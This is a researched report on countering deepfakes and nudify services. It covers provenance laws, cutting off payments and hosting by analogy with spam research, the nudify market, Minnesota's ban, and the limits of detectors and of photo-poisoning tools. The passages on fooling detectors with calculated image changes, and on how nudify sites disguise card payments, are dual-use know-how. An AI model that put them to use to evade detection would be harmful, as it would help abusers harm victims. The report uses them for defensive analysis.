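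Neither law can make an anonymous abuser keep a mark in place. The version of California's law that took effect in August required a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer had disabled the hidden disclosure. Revoking a licence may work against a business, but it does not delete a model that someone has already downloaded. China's rules partly address the problem by requiring platforms to label an upload as suspected AI content if they find other signs of generation, but looking for those signs again means relying on a detector.

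### Could platforms refuse unsigned pictures?

Gmail can reject an unsigned message from "Northbank" because the "From" line names the domain that should have signed it, and that domain's records contain an instruction to reject messages that fail the check. An unsigned photograph of a senator usually doesn't identify who should have signed it. Anyone might have taken it, so a platform has no records to check.

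Refusing images that lack a provenance record would also block far more legitimate material than refusing unsigned bulk email. Suppose 99% of legitimate bulk email is signed, but only 10% of genuine photographs reach a platform with an intact provenance record. Refusing the rest would block 1% of the legitimate email and 90% of the genuine photographs. Gmail and Yahoo imposed their rules on bulk senders about 20 years after SenderID came out. California's requirement for camera makers does not begin until 2028, and people will keep using their old phones long after that.

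Some honest people also have reason to avoid provenance records. A witness who films police violence may fear that a record could identify their phone. None of the duties in the table requires platforms to refuse unsigned pictures. California, for example, requires platforms to let users inspect any available provenance data, according to a California Assembly summary.

Platforms could apply a stricter rule to narrower groups, as Gmail and Yahoo did. They could refuse advertisements from businesses that have not proved their identity, which would make it harder to run investment scams with fake celebrities. Broadcasters could sign all their footage, so that software could warn viewers about an unsigned clip with a broadcaster's logo. In both cases the platform knows whose proof to ask for. Neither measure would do much for victims of sexual deepfakes, which do harm even when they deceive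 nobody.

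## The case for cutting off payments, hosting and tools

A criminal who sells counterfeit pills by email needs a website, a company to host it and a bank that will accept card payments. A business that sells fake nudes needs the same things, plus an AI model. Some researchers therefore want to cut these businesses off from their suppliers, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake. They look for a chokepoint, a service that abusers need and can replace only slowly or at high cost. If losing it makes the business unprofitable, the number of attempts should fall.

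### The business behind a spam message

By 2010 most spammers were advertisers for affiliate programmes, which supplied the online shop, took the payments, arranged delivery and typically paid the spammer 30% to 50% of each sale. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues set out to find which of the services behind this trade would be hardest to replace.

The researchers collected 968.9 million links from spam between August and October 2010, and their software visited the domains behind 98% of them. They then focused on drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and traced 365 million links to only 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands.

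One spam message shows how many suppliers a sale involved. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. It linked to a site with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The checkout page ran on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan. The researchers' order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

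To identify the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases from the sites. Banks authorised 76, and 56 payments eventually went through. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. When each programme is weighted by how much spam advertised it, three banks accounted for more than 95% of the trade. The figures for individual programmes imply about 63% for Azerigazbank, 17% for a bank in St Kitts and Nevis, and 15% for DnB Nord in Latvia.

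A few companies also dominated domain registration, but a supplier with a large market share is a chokepoint only if its customers cannot easily switch to another. The table shows how much the ease of switching varied between services.

| Service | Largest supplier's share | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% (NauNet, Russia) | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% (Evolva Telecom, Romania) | As little as $30 a month |
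| Card payments | Over 60% (Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan) | Days or weeks of checks |

To accept cards, a seller needs approval from a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. Even intermediaries that specialised in risky businesses took at least five days to open an account. There are thousands of banks, but few would knowingly handle such sales, and only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers.

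"Click Trajectories", a 2011 study of spam, proposed that American banks refuse card payments for certain kinds of goods when the money would go to a blacklisted bank. Investigators could update the blacklist by making a few test purchases, which would take less time than a seller needs to open an account at another bank. With spam filters, the spammer can usually adapt faster.

### What happened when brand owners complained

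Brand owners soon tried a version of this. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product online, and the card network would use the payment to identify the seller's bank. The bank then had to deal with the account or risk a fine. In June 2011, Visa made its rules stricter and its fines larger.

For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) placed 429 successful orders over two years with 40 programmes that sold drugs or pirated software. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account stopped appearing within 30 days of a complaint.

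Accounts also disappear for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened after an account went out of use with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase from the same programme | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
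| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made drug sellers change banks, but did not make them more likely to stop taking payments. Changing banks was still expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a seller could lose that money if its account closed. A seller that took $1 million a month could lose up to $600,000. McCoy and colleagues thought that some sellers lost more than $1 million.

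Software sellers suffered more, because one large software manufacturer complained about all the programmes and pursued each new account they opened. Late in 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. A week later the same participant wrote that every programme had closed, though at least two survived by removing the manufacturer's products from their shops. This worked because the manufacturer had no standing to complain about other companies' software.

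The drug sellers adapted in several ways:

- **Screening customers.** Some telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to keep investigators out. This also drove away real buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed.
- **Avoiding brands.** Some replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, so that the trademark owner would have less to complain about.
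- **Disguising sales.** In 2010 almost 90% of drug sales carried the correct category code. By mid-2012 close to 70% had a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics.
- **Offering other ways to pay.** Some turned to bank transfers or Western Union. Software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

The data end in mid-2012, about eight months after the software campaign began, so they cannot show that the effect lasted for years. Some of the refused orders may also have come from sellers who recognised the researchers as investigators. McCoy and colleagues concluded that occasional complaints raise sellers' costs, but that closing programmes requires pursuing each one relentlessly. This is also an arms race, but the defender spends a few tens of dollars on a test purchase, while the seller may lose a very large sum. The study did not measure whether people received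 less spam.

### Seizing a botnet

Taking down a botnet can reduce spam immediately. In March 2011 Microsoft and US marshals seized the servers that controlled Rustock, one of the largest botnets, and worldwide spam fell by about a third. Rustock had supplied 142 million of the links in Levchenko's study. Most of its domains were junk that its operators included to fill blocklists with useless entries.

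A spammer could replace infected computers more easily than a bank account. At the prices Levchenko and colleagues quote, 100,000 infected computers would have cost from $500 in Asia to $20,000 in Western countries, though building the system to control them would have taken more work. Spam's share of email is now well below its 2007 peak, but this is weak evidence that the seizure had a lasting effect, because Visa tightened its rules three months later and filters kept improving.

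### Customers who would not switch to Bitcoin

Cutting off card payments would achieve little if customers paid another way. The best evidence on this comes from vDOS, which charged customers to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. In 2015 researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen such services to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal began seizing the accounts and the money in them, according to Krebs on Security (2017). vDOS then switched from regulated payment companies to Bitcoin.

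In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy used the service's leaked database and found that customers who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. PYMNTS reported that the service's monthly revenue peaked at more than $42,000 just before PayPal acted and fell to just over $20,000 in the last full month on record.

vDOS lost half its revenue but stayed in business until someone hacked it and the police arrested its operators. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that it launched 915,000 attacks in two years and earned over $597,000, or about 65 cents per attack. The number of attacks may have fallen by less than half, because the remaining customers could have been the heaviest users.

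### The market for fake nudes

Nudify services have much in common with the spam trade. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted 181 websites in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), with a combined 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Someone who used several sites would count several times. Most sites give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions, sometimes for $1 or less per picture. The news site Indicator has estimated the market at about $36 million, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

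Nudify sites also pay affiliates to bring in customers. One site offers up to 40% of revenue, about what drug spammers earned, and claims to have paid out $2.6 million. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, says in *Don't Look at This Photograph* that it could not verify the claim.

Many of the sites rely on the same suppliers. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos examined 85 sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Visitors could sign in to 53 with a Google account. In ISD's larger sample, Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites and Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. ISD found no sign that the infrastructure companies knew what these customers were doing.

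The spam study suggests that Cloudflare's value as a chokepoint depends on how quickly its customers could leave, as well as on its large share. ISD thinks the sites could move to other providers quickly, so Cloudflare's refusal to serve them might do little unless other companies also refused. Many operators are also prepared for closures. Among 28 sites it examined closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to have common operators, who could send customers to another site if one closed.

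Payments are again the more promising target, but the sites now disguise them. ISD found the names of Square, Stripe or PayPal on dozens of sites but did not check whether those payment options worked. Some sites show a familiar card checkout and then convert the payment to cryptocurrency out of view. Customers don't need to know how to use Bitcoin, so the reluctance to use it that hurt vDOS may no longer protect anyone. Other sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One popular site recruits people to take payments through their personal accounts, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

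These payment arrangements involve new suppliers to pursue. A card network could act against a company that converts card payments into cryptocurrency for nudify sites, and Apple and Google could press Telegram to stop nudify services from accepting Stars. An investigator would have to follow each payment beyond the checkout page, as ISD did for its 28 sites, because the first company to handle the money may see only a purchase of digital currency.

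### What removals have achieved so far

Advertising is the easiest part of the supply chain to inspect because Meta publishes a library of its ads. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on nudify ads but ran more than 25,000 of them that year. A later audit found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Some of the ads led to scams that did not produce the promised nudes.

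Even a complete ban on advertising might have only a modest effect on established sites. Display ads brought 2.7% of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites ISD studied over three months, and social media brought 3.6%. More than half the visitors went directly to the site, and a quarter came from search engines. Advertising may matter more than these figures suggest, because someone who discovers a site through an ad may later return directly. App stores may have been more effective at limiting access. ISD easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer showed them.

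At least one major site has closed after losing a supplier. MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake sharing site with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025. The site's notice attributed the closure to data loss and a "critical service provider" ending its service. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the provider's identity and reasons were not known.

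The closure removed a large collection of fakes, but people could still make new ones. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had nearly two million visits to its main domain, more than twice its earlier monthly average.

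Lawsuits have also closed services. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 nudify tools, which led to two settlements and the closure of 11 websites in California, according to Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. But ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that new versions of removed tools appear quickly, sometimes under the same name.

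None of this shows that fewer people have become victims. It also isn't a fair test of what removing suppliers could do, because most of these actions were isolated. The software manufacturer succeeded by complaining about every seller and every new account. It owned the trademarks and could afford to keep going. A teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude of her has no trademark to enforce and may not know which site they used, so a regulator or a well-funded charity would have to make the test purchases and complaints on victims' behalf.

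### Laws against the tools

Laws against sexual deepfakes usually punish the people who make or share them. In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to ban the tools. Its law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The state senate passed the bill unanimously and all but one member of the house supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

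Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok image generator, sued Minnesota on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may ban distributing AI-generated nudes of real people without their consent, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). But it argued that the law violates freedom of speech because it also covers images that the person shown agreed to or even created, and defines intimate parts too broadly. It also objected that a company could face penalties even if it honestly tried to stop misuse. The US Justice Department supported xAI, according to Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026).

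In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, so the decision did not settle the free speech question. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons.

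The law was therefore in force for only two months, too short to judge its effect. If it survives, it will probably affect companies like xAI most, since they have offices, assets and lawyers that a court can reach. Small nudify operators are harder to punish. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, with registrations in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership rules. A ban could still help by giving banks and hosting companies a clear legal reason to refuse these operators.

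### Free models and lawful businesses

Cutting off payments gives some people who make fake nudes no reason to stop, because they run a free, open-weight image model on their own computers and don't need a payment company. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that users of the message board 4chan share links to models and techniques for making fake nudes. Some people on 4chan also fulfil strangers' requests without charge, and others admiringly call them "wizards".

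Free models do have suppliers, including websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where developers publish them. These sites can remove a model, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Some developers also ask for money. *Monet* (2026) examined 5,405 open image models adapted for harmful services and found 1,393 links to outside sites in the models' descriptions, including donation, purchase and subscription pages.

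Running a model takes more skill than uploading a photograph to a website, so closing the commercial services could still prevent much of the abuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 nudify services that let people without technical knowledge use open models. If nine in ten of their customers gave up when the services closed, and the rest learned to run a free model, far fewer people would make fakes. However, those who remained would be the most determined and might each make more fakes.

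Payment restrictions also affect lawful businesses. Many banks already refuse all pornography merchants as high-risk, according to McCoy and colleagues. High-risk businesses may pay 10% or more of their revenue to process cards, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop. A bank that faces fines for serving nudify sites may find it cheaper to drop every adult business that uses AI than to check whether the people in its images consented. A lawful business that loses its account would have the same trouble replacing it as the spammers did.

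## Do detectors work on fakes they were not trained on?

A detector can recognise nearly every fake in laboratory tests but do little better than guessing on fakes from social media. The generalisation gap is the drop in accuracy when a detector is used on kinds of fake that were not in its training data. Until developers find examples of a new kind of fake, they can train the detector only on old ones.

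### What a detector learns

A detector can improve its score in training by using any feature that separates the fakes from the genuine items, even one unrelated to fakery. If the developers saved the genuine photographs as JPEG files and the fakes in another format, the detector can score well just by recognising JPEG compression. Miyachi and Uys note a similar problem with GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures, where differences in compression and picture size distorted test results.

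Other clues come from the image generator, but only some generators leave them. Many generators make a small, coded version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves faint traces. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of the 21 generators in one test, but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on these traces, but they are not sure because it did well on some other generators that don't enlarge a coded version.

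Suppose a detector flags a trace that appears in 95% of fakes from known generators and 1% of genuine pictures. If a new generator's fakes contain the trace no more often than genuine pictures do, the detector will catch at most 1% of those fakes. Its false positive rate will stay at 1%, so the operator will see fewer alarms and may conclude that there are fewer fakes.

### Tests on fakes from social media

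In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had actually come across. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could check suspicious items. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

The researchers first ran nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, as their developers had released them. They then trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies.

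| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source detectors on their original tests (average AUC) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The same detectors on the new collection (average AUC) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Best open-source detector after further training (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial detector (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Best commercial detector (accuracy) | 78% | 89% | 82% |

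Chandra and colleagues report that the detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual results they list imply about 41% for video. A perfect AUC is 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so these detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell fakes from genuine items.

No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy when Chandra's team tested the versions available in December 2024. One of the seven companies, AI or Not, advertises 98.9% on its website. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, the company measured that figure on an academic collection. AI or Not told NewsGuard in May 2026 that low image quality can contribute to false positives. Its product may have improved since the version Chandra's team tested.

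The collection is probably harder for detectors than a platform's ordinary traffic, because people often submitted items they could not judge. The results may overstate the accuracy of commercial audio detectors, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Some errors had recognisable causes. Even after further training, the audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which people often add to fakes. The video detectors did worse when only some of the faces were fake, or when someone had altered an object or a body instead of a face. Most of these detectors are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout and that only faces are changed.

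Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, found a similar gap with more recent fakes. Their collection, DeepFake-MIX, has more than 50,000 video clips and covers 26 ways of making fakes. They tested eight detectors on its clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and all eight did worse than on their usual tests. One was 99% accurate on FaceForensics++, a widely used collection from 2019, but only 69% accurate on these clips.

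Yang and colleagues blame detectors' failures on old training data and the way people edit videos for social media. They calculate that 82% of existing collections rely on methods more than three years old. They tested the effect of editing by adding subtitles, watermarks, stickers and scrolling comments to older test videos. Subtitles alone cut one detector's accuracy from 91% to 47%. Beauty filters also caused errors. One detector wrongly flagged 39% of genuine images after heavy skin smoothing, up from 27%, and missed 35% of fakes after heavy face brightening, up from 22%. Users add subtitles and filters for ordinary reasons, so a detector can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it.

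Testing many detectors at once gives similar results. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method was right 75.0% of the time and the worst 37.5%, and none did well everywhere.

### When the threshold is wrong

A detector may also score new fakes higher than genuine images but still below its threshold for calling an image fake. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 genuine. The detectors included commercial services, free programs and general AI models such as Gemini and Claude. The table shows five of them, each at a threshold of 0.5, and the result of calling every image fake.

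| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend (commercial) | 99% | 3 of 21 | 96% | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 84% | 2 of 21 | 85% | 0.890 |
| TruthScan (commercial) | 35% | 0 of 21 | 49% | 0.923 |
| Hive (commercial) | 30% | 0 of 21 | 45% | 0.900 |
| dima806 (free) | 100% | 19 of 21 | 81% | 0.655 |
| Calling everything fake | 100% | 21 of 21 | 79% | 0.500 |

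TruthScan and Hive usually scored fakes higher than real images, but they missed about two-thirds of the fakes because most scored below the 0.5 threshold. A customer could lower the threshold, but would need labelled examples of current fakes to know how far. The free detector was 81% accurate, which is hardly better than if it had labelled every image fake.

The test is too small to show which product is best. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 21 in the test. Most of the images were also no more than 256 pixels across, which removes fine detail that many detectors need.

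BitMind's detector had the same trouble with its threshold in another test. Its scores separated pictures with small AI-generated patches from genuine pictures almost perfectly, with AUCs of about 0.98 or higher for four editing tools. But at its usual threshold, it caught only 41% to 53% of each tool's pictures. Their scores were probably low because most of each picture was genuine.

### Evidence that detection can generalise

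Some detectors work on fakes from unfamiliar generators. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with a general-purpose video model that had not been trained to detect fakes. They added a simple classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's features, and trained the classifier on genuine videos and fakes from a single generator. Across 31 generators, including that one, the resulting detector had an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector.

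Pagon and colleagues interpret this as a warning about the tests. If a simple classifier can nearly match specialised detectors, a high score may not show that a detector has learned much about forgery. The result is also encouraging, because general features learned without any fakes carried over to many new generators. However, AUCs varied widely, from 0.63 on one generator to 1.00 on others. In a similar test on English speech from 84 voice generators, the classifier caught 89% of fakes on average but only 39% of those from DeepGram.

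The researchers could partly predict which generators' fakes the classifier would do badly on. They used the general model's features to compare each new generator's output with the genuine items and the fakes in the training data. The classifier tended to do well when the new fakes were closer to the old fakes and badly when they were closer to the genuine items. A developer could use this comparison to decide which new generators to collect examples from first.

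Miyachi and Uys provide the broadest evidence of success, from tests of BitMind's own product on 19 public collections. Without training on the TrueMedia.org collection, the product had an AUC of 0.915 on its images and 0.822 on its videos. The best commercial detectors in the earlier study had scored 0.90 and 0.79. The gap for images is small enough to be chance, and BitMind's system, which dates from April 2026, had the advantage of being more than a year newer than those detectors.

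BitMind's video detector for faces also scored 0.947 on a well-known collection of face swaps, where a leading research detector had scored 0.843. Before testing, Miyachi and Uys removed clips that closely resembled BitMind's training data. Benhama, Allili and Hamadene (2026) describe a much simpler system in *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling*. It tracks 68 measurements of a face from frame to frame, such as the distance between the eyes and the evenness of the lighting. They report strong results on four older collections and good generalisation to two others.

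### How much retraining helps

BitMind relies on continuous retraining, which allows a more direct test of whether new data closes the gap. Miyachi and Uys ran versions of the system from different dates on the same fakes, which came from generators missing from the oldest version's training data.

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
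| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Between November and April, ranking errors fell by 38% for images and 53% for video. The later versions had trained on other fakes from the same generators, so the gains show how much the system improves once it has examples from a generator. Only the November scores measure how well it works on generators it was not trained on. The system's design also changed between versions, so some of the improvement may not come from newer data.

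The researchers also tested the April version on fakes that participants in BitMind's competition made in late June and early July. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with little change over three weeks. That is a good result for a detector more than two months old. But the fakes came from the same competition that supplies BitMind's training data, so they may resemble that data more closely than other fakes would. The test also included no genuine images or videos, so it could not measure false positives.

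Retraining would stop helping if AI output became statistically identical to genuine material. Sadasivan and colleagues described this limit for text. Most image generators do not seem close to it, because detectors still almost always score fakes from many recent ones as more likely to be fake than real images. For now, the delay between a generator's release and the next detector update is a larger problem. If a detector catches 95% of fakes from generators it was trained on and 20% from new ones, and new ones make 40% of the fakes, it will catch 65% overall. Its overall detection rate depends as much on how quickly abusers switch generators as on how good the detector is.

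### Deliberate evasion

Detectors do much worse when someone alters a fake to fool them. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) made small, calculated changes to 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine images. The accuracy of six detectors fell from between 37% and 84% to below 2%. Five of the six had scored no higher than about 52% before the changes, so most were already little or no better than guessing. The changes also fooled detectors on genuine images, so an attacker could make a real photograph look fake to them.

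A detector is harder to fool when attackers cannot examine it, but keeping it private does not fully protect it. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on images that other researchers had altered to fool seven detectors. Its AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.821 with moderate changes and to 0.695 with the strongest ones.

Even crude changes to an image can make detectors less accurate. In a test of face swaps, shrinking the images cut an older detector's AUC from 0.857 to 0.361, which means it tended to rate genuine faces as more likely to be fake than swapped ones. The AUC of BitMind's detector fell less, from 0.936 to 0.799.

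Because of these weaknesses, Hashmi and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of certifying an image as authentic only if AI generators cannot closely reproduce it, and giving no verdict otherwise. This would avoid calling a genuine photograph fake, but would leave many genuine photographs uncertified.

### How well people do

People also do worse on fakes from newer generators. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that US adults were right 71% of the time on images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of the time on images from models released since 2025, when guessing would give 50%.

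People's accuracy at spotting AI-generated images varies with the choice of images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz and found that 62% were right. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) picked difficult examples, and 165 people averaged 54%, with little improvement when they tried again. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes* reports a study in which people were right on about five images out of six, but many of the fakes had obvious flaws such as extra fingers.

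Training can help people spot AI-generated faces. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that five minutes of training on common AI errors improved results in a test of 664 people by researchers at four British universities. The training helped super-recognisers, people with exceptional face recognition, about as much as everyone else, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. However, a software update or a different prompt can remove such errors, according to Scientific American.

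Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* by training people on their overall impression of a face. AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, but less expressive and memorable. Forty-five participants completed six rounds of 96 faces, learning whether each face was real and then rating it on qualities like these. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best came close to a perfect score, according to *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026). The average must therefore have started at about 50% or lower, so participants were probably doing no better than guessing before training.

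The experiment used faces from StyleGAN, an older type of generator. In University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel said the team still needs to find out whether the training works on other AI-generated faces and how to make the benefits last. Few people may seek out such training, because most already think they can spot AI faces. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that this confidence was misplaced in a test of 125 people, including 36 super-recognisers.

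### Why rare fakes lead to false alarms

As the earlier platform example showed, most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate examines a million items. The table compares a video platform where 1% of uploads are fake with an email service where 80% of messages are spam.

| | Platform with 1% fakes | Email with 80% spam |
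|---|---|---|
| Fake or spam items | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 9,000 | 720,000 |
| Legitimate items | 990,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 49,500 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 99% |

The general formula, where *p* is the share of items that are fake, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, is:

**share of flags that are correct = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)**

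Catching every fake would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 15% to 17%. To raise it to 90% while catching 9,000 fakes, the platform could wrongly flag no more than 1,000 of its 990,000 genuine items. That is a false positive rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the original rate.

Current detectors miss many fakes in difficult material. When Miyachi and Uys set BitMind's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of real items in the TrueMedia.org collection, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. At those rates, if 1% of a platform's uploads were fake, about 37% of flagged images and 19% of flagged videos would be fake. A real platform could do better, because ordinary uploads may be easier to judge.

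Most published tests are also too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need to run about 3,000 genuine items with no false alarms. BitMind's video test on the TrueMedia.org collection had 429 genuine clips, and VendorBench-100 has 21 genuine images. Email filters have an advantage because spam is common and the best filters rarely block legitimate mail.

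### Automatic blocking and human review

If the platform in the example blocked everything its detector flagged, it would remove more than five genuine videos for every fake. It could send flagged videos to human reviewers instead, but reviewers who only look at the videos may not help much. Suppose they are right 62% of the time, as in Roca's quiz, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. They would correctly identify 5,580 of the 9,000 fakes but also judge 18,810 of the 49,500 genuine videos to be fake. The share of removed videos that are fake would rise from 15% to only 23%, and the platform would let through 3,420 fakes that its detector had caught.

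Reviewers do much better when they can investigate. Chandra's team labelled its collection by examining each item, searching for original sources and consulting fact-checkers. When the team leader checked a sample of the labels, the leader and the original labeller disagreed about whether an item was real or fake in at most 2.1% of cases, although the team excluded items it could not resolve. If a platform's reviewers were right 98% of the time, about 90% of their removals would be correct. But at ten minutes per item, checking all 58,500 flagged videos would take one person 9,750 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

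A platform can reduce that work by using the detector where fakes are more common. If 30% of user-reported videos are fake, 89% of flags would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates. Reported videos may be harder to judge, so the platform would have to measure both rates on them separately. It could also ask someone who knows whether the video is real, as YouTube does when it shows possible fakes to the person whose face appears in them.

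The platform could then set a different threshold for each action. A fairly low score might be enough to send a video for review, while automatic blocking would require a score that genuine videos almost never reach. Current detectors would miss many new fakes at that stricter threshold.

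## Who can still adapt after the other side has acted?

A developer who learns of a new spam trick can change the filter before the next day's mail arrives. The owner of a protected photograph cannot strengthen the protection on a copy that a stranger has already downloaded, and the stranger can keep that copy until someone finds a way to remove the protection.

Suppose a mail filter and a protected photograph each face a 20% chance per year that someone will find a way to beat it. If the filter's developers need ten days to respond, its users get poor filtering for an average of two days a year. The photograph has a 33% chance of still being protected after five years and 11% after ten. A better version of the protection tool does not change those odds for copies other people already have.

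### Face recognition

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) gave an early and clear account of this problem, using Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey. The user has to decide how to alter a photograph before the company that scrapes it decides how to train its model, and the company can retrain whenever a better method appears. The alteration therefore has to work against every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable, and a model trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

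The researchers argued that this is not even an arms race. If no company could beat a new version of Fawkes, a company could still train only on photographs posted before that version's release, whose protection it had already overcome, or only on photographs from before such tools existed.

The researchers tested the argument on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity played a user who had protected every photograph the company could train on, and the model tried to recognise that person in unaltered ones. An ordinary model misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then trained the model on other people's photographs, with and without the tools' alterations, so that it learned to ignore the alterations. Its error rate for protected users fell to the average for everyone else. They also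 built a classifier that found 99.8% of altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered.

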